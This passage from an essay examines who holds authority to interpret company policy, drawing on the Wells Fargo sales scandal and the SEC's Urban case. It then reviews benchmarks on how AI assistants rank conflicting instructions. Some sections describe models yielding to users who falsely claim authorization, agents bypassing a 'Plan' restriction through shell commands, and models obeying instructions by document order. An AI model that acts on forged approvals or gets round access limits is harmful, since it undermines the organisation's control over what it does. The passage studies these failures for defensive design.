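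Staff also took "customer harm" to mean only financial harm, such as fees, so opening an account in someone's name without permission counted as harmless if it cost the customer nothing. Risk, law and HR broadly accepted this view until 2015. Having three departments therefore gave no more protection than having one. An AI assistant that sorted every department's reports under one heading could create the same problem much faster.

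When departments wrote a report together, it was also hard to tell who had left something out. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, the board's risk committee asked how many employees the bank had dismissed for sales violations. A draft report included the figure, about 1% of regional bank employees in 2013 and 2014. It was removed during a call between the Community Bank and the legal team, and none of the participants interviewed by the directors' lawyers could remember why. Emails suggest that the Community Bank's risk officer had called the figure unreliable, although the head of investigations had defended the data. The committee was told of 230 dismissals from a single investigation. The totals, including resignations, were 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014.

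### What Wells Fargo changed

The bank moved 4,100 risk employees from the business units to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. HR heads in the business units began reporting to corporate HR. A new office combined ethics, internal investigations and oversight of sales practices and complaints, and was to report to the full board at least twice a year.

These changes gave the control functions more independence, but they don't show that independence solved the problem, because the bank also abolished the sales goals, rewrote the bonus plan and dismissed five senior executives. Allegations had also fallen from 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013 to 958 in the first quarter of 2016, before most of the reorganization. By then, the goals had been growing more slowly and the bank had been paying more attention to the problem.

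The directors were also judging a failure that had happened under their own oversight. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called their report a nominally "independent" but "in-house" analysis. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that it failed to get at the root causes. The directors did criticize the board, mainly for acting too slowly, but an explanation that blames company structure and managers who withheld information suits a board. Tolstedt and Bacon declined to be interviewed. The dismissal figures and the 2004 warning are stronger evidence than the directors' conclusions about why nobody acted.

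### The lawyer whose advice Retail Sales rejected

Ferris, Baker Watts was a regional brokerage with about 700 employees. Theodore Urban, its general counsel, also ran compliance, HR and internal audit, so he was in charge of most of the control functions. Louis Akers ran Retail Sales, which brought in 70 to 75% of the firm's revenue. In the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), administrative law judge Brenda Murray describes how the two men dealt with Stephen Glantz, a broker who joined in January 2003 with an $800,000 signing bonus.

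Glantz later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. He had helped inflate the price of Innotrac stock and traded heavily in the accounts of customers who trusted him, including a young widow living on a settlement.

The firm had divided Glantz's supervision between a branch manager in Ohio, who was to watch his retail accounts, and the head of institutional sales in Baltimore, who was to watch his institutional ones. Glantz labeled some retail accounts institutional so that they would get less scrutiny, which in effect let him choose who was supposed to supervise him. The branch manager said the institutional accounts were someone else's responsibility. Urban recalled the head of institutional sales accepting the job, but Glantz testified that the same man claimed to have refused it.

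In May 2003 compliance staff sent senior managers, including the chief executive, Roger Calvert, a memo warning of a breakdown in who "shares or owns" the supervision of Glantz. Calvert testified that he had received the memo as a member of the credit committee, not as chief executive, and that he expected others to deal with it.

Urban influenced that committee, which limited purchases of Innotrac on terms he had drafted, but he had less influence over Retail Sales. In December 2004 a compliance officer called three of Glantz's customers and found that they knew nothing about recent trades in their accounts. Urban told Akers to fire Glantz. Akers shouted at him, accused compliance of a witch-hunt and objected to losing a broker who brought in so much money. Urban repeated the advice in writing. Akers still refused, but offered to supervise Glantz personally. Urban thought this second best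 but accepted it.

The new arrangement had thirteen written conditions and one named supervisor, so it was clear who was responsible, but it still failed. Akers was supposed to contact at least three of Glantz's customers every month. When the compliance director reminded him, he called the three whom compliance had already reached. The manager of Glantz's new branch saw the worst trading figures he had ever seen but did nothing for months because Akers was in charge. Glantz left at the end of 2005. The firm later paid about $8.5 million to his customers and to the receiver of a fund that had traded through him.

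When two managers shared the supervision, each left it to the other. Putting one person in charge worked no better, because that person valued the broker's revenue and a more worried manager now had a reason to stay out. A company that names a single interpreter for a policy should therefore still encourage other departments to raise objections.

### Who was responsible for Glantz

In October 2009 the SEC accused Urban of failing to supervise Glantz reasonably. Under an earlier SEC decision, a company lawyer can count as a supervisor if they have enough "responsibility, ability or authority" to affect an employee's conduct. The SEC's enforcement staff argued that once Urban got involved, he had to act vigorously. They said that if Akers wouldn't listen, Urban should have gone to the board, and if the board did nothing, he should have resigned and told the regulators. An expert witness for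 Urban replied that the test, taken literally, would make a general counsel the supervisor of every broker in the firm.

Judge Murray decided in September 2010 that Urban was Glantz's supervisor, even though Urban "did not have the power normally associated ..." (quoted in CMM LLP, 2011). But Murray also found that Urban had acted reasonably, and imposed no sanction. ABA Journal's *Gen'l Counsel Did His Job, Didn't Fail to Supervise Rogue Broker* quotes the judge's description of Urban's work as "cautious, objective, thorough, and reasonable".

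In the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2012), the commissioners were evenly divided and dismissed the proceeding. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Dismisses "Failure to Supervise" Enforcement Proceeding Against Broker-Dealer General Counsel* (2012) explains that the dismissal left Murray's decision "of no effect". The commissioners therefore did not rule on whether an adviser becomes responsible when a business unit rejects the advice.

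If advisers are never responsible, they can write a memo and consider their duty done, but if getting involved makes them responsible, a cautious lawyer may prefer not to ask about a suspicious broker at all. A company can reduce this problem by authorizing advisers to take a specific step, such as suspending trading in an account while someone above both departments reviews it.

The case offers limited evidence about interpreting policies because Urban and Akers disagreed about whether to dismiss Glantz, not about what a rule meant. Glantz also lied repeatedly, compliance had only seven or eight people for about 275 brokers, and both managers who were supposed to watch Glantz stood to earn a share of his commissions. Those problems would have caused trouble however the firm had assigned authority.

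### When people relay someone else's approval

Glantz also took advantage of the distance between departments by claiming approvals he didn't have. In early 2003 he lied to the head of operations, saying Calvert had allowed him to trade for the fund before its account reached the firm. He also said he had discussed the fund in detail with Akers's deputy, who denied it.

Glantz's claim of February 2005 is closest to a relayed reading, a report of what another department supposedly said a policy means. The conditions of his supervision required him to work only from one branch. He emailed Akers, copying the compliance director, that he had met all thirteen conditions and that Akers and Urban had agreed he could work from that branch, another branch or his laptop. Urban testified that he had never allowed Glantz to work from the other branch. Murray does not list Urban among the email's recipients,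 so the email itself gave him no chance to object.

Relayed statements can be accurate. Urban told his compliance director that he had informed Calvert of the concerns about Glantz. Calvert later denied knowing about much of this, but Murray found him not credible and accepted that Urban had generally passed on what he and Calvert discussed. Asking the supposed source is a good check, but it works best at the time, before anyone has a reason to deny what was said. Urban believed he had given Calvert a copy of his memo recommending dismissal, but Calvert denied receiving it, and a search of his files didn't find it.

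Honest people can also leave out important information. At Wells Fargo, the task force that had considered the 2004 warning about sales goals later wrote a memo to Tolstedt and Callahan about its work. The memo didn't include what the warning said, so anyone who read only the memo wouldn't have known that investigators had recommended cutting the goals.

The easiest way for a company to guard against false claims of approval is to copy in the person who supposedly gave it. If a sales manager says that legal cleared the engineer's weekend course, legal should be able to see that claim while there is still time to correct it.

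### What evidence would settle the question

Two failures can't show which arrangement works better. If 90% of large companies divided authority over their policies, about 90% of scandals would happen at companies with divided authority even if the division made no difference. Successes are also harder to see, because nobody commissions a report when a compliance officer talks a sales manager out of a bad idea.

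A better test would compare the same company before and after it names a single interpreter for a policy. It would need to measure at least how often employees get a wrong answer and how long they wait for a reliable one. To count errors, reviewers who don't know which arrangement produced each answer could check a random sample. They should also record how many employees each mistake affected, because a single interpreter may make fewer mistakes but repeat each one across the company.

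A before-and-after comparison could still mislead. Companies often reorganize after a scandal, when errors would probably have fallen anyway, as the allegations at Wells Fargo did. A better test would be to name an interpreter for a random half of the company's policies first and compare them with the other half.

The company would have to check about 1,350 answers under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 7%, using the usual 5% significance test. It would need more if mistakes clustered in a few badly written policies. Collecting that many answers was hard when employees asked their managers in person. A company whose AI assistant logs its answers could draw the sample in an afternoon, but people would still have to review it.

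The study should also separate noticing a problem from acting on it, since Wells Fargo was much better at noticing problems than at acting on them. For each serious problem, the company could record when a department first raised it, when someone with the power to fix it heard about it, and when that person made a decision. If naming an interpreter sped up the last two steps but led other departments to stop raising problems, the company would decide faster but miss some of the problems it used to hear about.

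## Whether AI systems can tell whose reading has authority

A company can name an interpreter for every policy and still get inconsistent answers if its AI assistant can't tell which reading came from that interpreter. The approaches described so far differ on which department the assistant should follow, but nearly all of them require it to identify who has authority and to keep to the rule when somebody objects or claims to have approval. Even the strictest-reading rule works only if the assistant knows which departments' readings count.

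Assistants are at a disadvantage in judging whose reading has authority because many are still built around a single user, as Chen and colleagues note in their review of 58 studies. The experiments below measure parts of the skill a company needs, but none involves two departments of equal rank that read the same policy differently.

### What developers ask of their models

A principal is a person or organization whose instructions an AI system is meant to give weight to. Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, names three kinds: Anthropic, "operators" (the companies and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, treating an operator much like an employer and a user much like an adult member of the public. The order is "not a strict hierarchy", because users have some protections that operators can't remove. For example, an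 operator can't have Claude deceive users in ways that damage their interests.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar "chain of command" that runs from OpenAI to developers to users. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized the spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. But a model can't determine from faithfulness to human intent alone whose intent counts when the legal and compliance departments disagree.

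A workplace assistant built on Claude ranks the company above its users, but that ranking doesn't establish which department has authority. The company is the operator and gives its orders through the configured instructions. An engineer and the chief compliance officer are both users when they type into the same chat window, because a person's status depends on their role in the conversation. Compliance's guidance page has less authority than either of them. If a search retrieves it, Claude should treat any instructions in it as information, not commands.

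The passages on principals in the January 2026 constitution don't address users who have authority over different areas, such as one who decides what counts as pay and another who decides what counts as a conflict. Askell and colleagues expected to add guidance on settings where roles are unclear, so a company should check the current version. Even if the constitution told Claude to respect such a division, Claude could do so only if the company described the division to it.

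The configured instructions are the natural place to tell Claude whose reading of a policy has authority. Operators may have Claude believe what users say about their occupation, but that would be a poor choice here because a sales manager could claim to work in compliance. Telling Claude to follow the interpreter listed in the policy library would be safer.

This also favors whichever department builds the assistant. If HR builds it, the model may receive HR's reading as the company's own instruction and compliance's reading as a search result.

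### Following rank when instructions conflict

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models could handle requests from several people at once. In its test, Muses-Bench, each invented user has an authority score from 1 to 10 based on seniority. An intern scores 1, a manager 6 and a chief executive 9 or 10. The model is supposed to satisfy everyone where it can and follow the higher-ranked user where requests conflict.

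One part of the test measures selection. The model lists the requests it would accept, and its score is

F1 = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (all requests accepted + all valid requests).

If five requests are valid and a model accepts four requests, three of them valid, its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or about 67%. The score falls both when a model accepts requests it should refuse and when it refuses requests it should accept.

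Another part measures execution by having a program check what share of the requirements, such as a 100-word limit, the model's responses meet. The table compares execution scores when users' requests were compatible and when they conflicted.

| Model | Selection | Execution, compatible requests | Execution, conflicting requests | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 3.0 |
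| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 94.2 | 86.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 10.4 |

The best models are good at selection when the instructions spell out who outranks whom. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 97.3. A newer model isn't always better, since GPT-5.4 scored 74.4 and the older GPT-5.1 scored 94.5. Companies may already be using models newer than these, and should test the one they have.

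Conflict may explain only part of the fall. Yang and colleagues also gave four older models the top-ranked users' requests without the rival ones. Qwen3-30B improved by 11.0 points and GPT-4o-mini by 5.8, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.1 points lower. For at least the last two models, many of the errors must have had another cause, such as harder requirements.

Telling models more clearly who has authority had mixed results in a test by Yang and colleagues. They added a register of each user's verified identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. This raised Qwen3-30B's score by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be chance. A well-written policy framework pasted into an assistant's instructions may therefore help less than its writers expect.

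Yang and colleagues also tried a gate that removed every request except those of the top-ranked users before the model saw them. GPT-4o-mini's score rose 15.3 points, while Qwen3-30B's fell 5.2. The drop could be due to chance, though they note that filtering can remove context a model needs. In the outside-work example, a gate that removed legal's and HR's statements would prevent the assistant from following them, but it would also prevent the assistant from telling the engineer that the departments disagree.

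These results are hard to apply to a company mainly because Muses-Bench tests seniority. Compliance's claim to interpret the outside-work policy doesn't depend on outranking legal or HR, and it covers only that policy. If each person had a single authority score, a vice president of sales would prevail over a junior compliance analyst on every subject.

In a variation closer to a company's situation, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, so it seems to have relied partly on titles. A company whose policy owners are fairly junior has reason to check its own assistant for the same reliance. Even here, though, the models could see numbers showing who prevailed.

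Yang and colleagues think an assistant should judge who has authority from explicit, auditable policies on matters such as ownership and delegation. They don't recommend a fixed hierarchy, and they think users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

Another Muses-Bench task replaces rank with a list of people who may see a particular resource, such as a salary database. Some users who aren't on the list falsely claim to be authorized. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping information from unauthorized users fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9, but correctly served only 60.4% of authorized users. Deciding who may see a secret is simpler than deciding what a policy means, but an assistant could make similar mistakes with a policy. It might name the right interpreter at first and then defer to an insistent sales manager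 after ten messages, or be so suspicious that it disregards a genuine ruling.

Keeping track of who holds which position is also difficult for AI systems. In a scheduling task, Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on a time that one participant had just refused. An assistant could tell the engineer that the departments agree when they don't. When a single organizer supplied everyone's availability, the success rates of all four models that Yang and colleagues retested rose by 15 to 32 points. This is some reason to give an assistant one maintained record of the departments' positions instead of having it piece them together from separate conversations.

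### How document order could decide the answer

If a model can't reliably identify the interpreter, irrelevant features of the input may determine which reading it follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured the effect of three such features: an instruction's position, the chat role that carries it and the label that names its source. Their benchmark, WhoWins, varies these features while keeping the wording fixed. It has 1,080 scenarios in which a model receives up to five instructions that it can't follow together. In one scenario, each instruction demands a different style for the same field names. They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran most of them with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of 26 setups.

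The position of the instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63%, and the models followed the later instruction more often in 16 of the 26 setups.

The message's role had less consistent effects. When an instruction in the first message, which normally holds the configured instructions, conflicted with a later one, Qwen 3 models followed the first instruction only 6 to 17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 models 12 to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank such messages above users' messages, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. Companies therefore can't assume that a policy will prevail just because they put it in the configured instructions.

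A text label sometimes worked better than the message role. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the same policy took precedence more often as a labeled user message than in the configured instructions, by 6 to 49 points in every setup. Laddha and colleagues point out that the configured instructions also contain the tool descriptions, so the policy's position beside them might explain the difference.

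The finding about position is the most worrying for policy questions, because an assistant often receives several search results in one message. If the engineer asks about an "honorarium", the search may list HR's honoraria page first, while a colleague with the same invitation who asks about "outside paid work" may get compliance's guidance first. The two could get opposite answers from the same two documents.

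Suppose an assistant follows the first document 80% of the time, and 1,000 engineers ask about such courses. The assistant tells 800 of them to seek approval if compliance's guidance always comes first, but only 200 if HR's page does. An update to the search software that reversed this order could therefore change the advice for 600 engineers, possibly without anyone in compliance or HR noticing.

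That is an extrapolation, because WhoWins mostly used one-line commands, and a model that reads two reasoned memos may weigh their arguments or notice which department owns the policy. The results also cover only three families of open-weight models. But a company can test its own assistant by asking each question twice, reversing the order of the documents the second time.

Declaring an order of priority helped but did not solve the problem. Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the models that the lowest number takes priority. With reasoning on, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed this order in 95% of the replies that followed one of the instructions, up from 76% without it. But no setup reached 95% of all usable replies, even with only two levels of priority, when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures.

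The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found a warning or hedge in at most 2.92% of replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions. A company that wants its assistant to report disagreements between departments should tell it to and check that it does.

### Keeping authority outside the model

A company can avoid some of these problems by using ordinary software to record and enforce who has authority over what. It first needs to know who can actually do what. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant's authority by which operations and decisions are open to them, which resources these cover and what approvals are involved. For each outcome, it then finds the smallest groups of people and AI agents that can produce it.

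They applied this method to 13 configurations of three coding agents and 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. The names of the settings were a poor guide to their effects. In OpenAI's Codex, switching from a mode that asks for approval to "Full Access" raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it removed the need for a reviewer's participation in 279 outcomes. In OpenCode, the "Plan" setting stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way. The agent can still change them through typed system commands, so it can achieve everything possible under the less restricted "Build" setting.

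Suppose a company's policy states that only compliance may approve outside work, but the assistant can also mark a request as approved through HR's software. The assistant then has authority in practice that the policy doesn't give it. To find such gaps, the company would trace every way a request can end up approved. Adding a second AI agent as a check helps only if both agents must agree, because if either can approve a request alone, the company has added another way for requests to be approved.

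The power to make something happen, such as approving a request, is different from the authority to interpret a policy. An assistant that can't approve requests can still tell an engineer that no request is necessary. A company therefore has to control both the actions an assistant can take and the readings of the policy it receives.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the assistant sees a short list of roles, such as basic customer support, and picks the one it needs. It then receives that role's instructions and tools together, and software outside the model blocks any tool that doesn't belong to a role the assistant has picked.

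In one test, a user with access only to basic support asked the assistant to delete some accounts, claiming that a manager had approved this verbally. Six models handled the request safely in 58% of 60 trials when they had every tool available and no role limits, and in all 60 trials when role limits applied. Across the 13 tasks, the blocking software stopped every forbidden action that reached it.

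The results call for caution because Stettler and colleagues work for the company that sells the system, and they tested a simulation of its authorization software. Some models also failed to complete the steps for picking a role. Another arrangement, where a coordinator could call only a restricted set of specialist agents, also handled the account request safely every time. But the basic point depends little on the experiment, because no argument can make ordinary software accept a tool that isn't on its list.

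The same method could supply policy readings. When the assistant gets a question about outside work, the company's software could give it the policy along with compliance's published reading, so the assistant wouldn't have to rely on a search through old pages. The software couldn't determine whether an honorarium is pay, but it could make sure the assistant received the answer from the department with the authority to decide.

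### An authority record for the outside-work policy

To do this, the software needs a record of who interprets each policy. An ownership clause like the model clause above creates the authority, and the record puts it in a form that software can check. Suppose the company has adopted that clause. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Department | Compliance, through the Chief Compliance Officer or the deputy |
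| Policy | Outside-work policy, version 3 |
| Scope | The meaning of the policy's words, but not facts, exemptions, amendments or questions of law |
| Date | In force from March 2, 2026; next check due March 2, 2027 |
| Verification | Signed approval by the Chief Operating Officer, stored in the policy library |

When the engineer asks about the weekend course, the model identifies the outside-work policy as relevant. The software then finds the record, checks the signature and dates, and confirms that version 3 is still current. It gives the model the compliance department's published reading, marked as binding, and statements from legal and HR, marked as non-binding views. The assistant tells the engineer to apply for approval and mentions that legal and HR disagree.

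The scope field leaves out exemptions, so the assistant has to check the sales unit's claim of a standing approval separately. If a sales manager writes that legal cleared these courses last year, the assistant doesn't change its advice, because the record shows that legal doesn't interpret this policy.

A model might still ignore the word "binding", as models in WhoWins sometimes ignored declared priorities. The approval software should therefore keep a request open until an authorized person has decided it. This protects the company when the assistant acts, but not when it only gives the engineer bad advice.

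The record doesn't help if the model picks the wrong policy, for example by treating the honorarium as a gift. If compliance hasn't published a reading, the record shows only whom to ask. Anyone who can edit the record can also change whose reading the model follows, so the company should log every change and require approval from the executive who assigned the authority.

Stale records are harder to catch. Suppose the company moves the policy to HR in October and nobody updates the record. The signature is genuine, the next check isn't due until March, and the assistant keeps following the compliance department's reading. The best protection is a rule that a transfer takes effect only when the record changes, which gives HR a good reason to make sure somebody updates it.

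### An experiment with departments of equal rank

An assistant can't use seniority scores or priority numbers to settle a disagreement between two departments of equal rank. A more useful experiment would give it two such departments with different but reasonable readings of one policy, and vary whether the rule about which department owns the policy is present, absent or out of date.

When the rule is present, a current record names one department as the interpreter, and the assistant should follow that department's reading. When the rule is absent, the assistant should report the disagreement without calling either reading binding. In the stale condition, an old record names one department, but a later, properly approved notice transfers the policy to the other, so the assistant should follow the new interpreter's reading.

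The experimenters would need to vary three things that could otherwise mislead them: which department is the interpreter, which department gives which reading, and whose document comes first. Each has two options, so every policy needs eight versions when the rule is present and eight when it is stale. When the rule is absent, there is no interpreter to vary, so four versions are enough. With 120 policies, that makes 2,400 questions for each model.

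These variations matter because a model could follow the interpreter half the time by accident. The table shows how four kinds of model would behave when the rule is present.

| What the model follows | How often it follows the interpreter | Answer changes if the documents trade places? | Answer changes if the departments trade readings? | Answer changes if the other department becomes the interpreter? |
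|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ownership rule | 100% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The first document | 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reading it finds most convincing | 50% | No | No | No |
| A favorite department, such as legal | 50% | No | Yes | No |

Real models would probably mix these habits. If a model followed the interpreter 75% of the time, the last three columns would help show whether its errors came from document order, its own opinion or a preference for lawyers. The company would need a different remedy for each cause.

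With 120 policies, a score near 90% would have a margin of error of about five points. The experimenters could then repeat the questions after ten rounds of objections from a sales manager, since Muses-Bench found that some models' restraint weakens over long conversations. They should also run the test with and without software that looks up the record. If the software raises scores when the rule is present but lowers them when it is out of date, a company would know to focus on keeping the records current.
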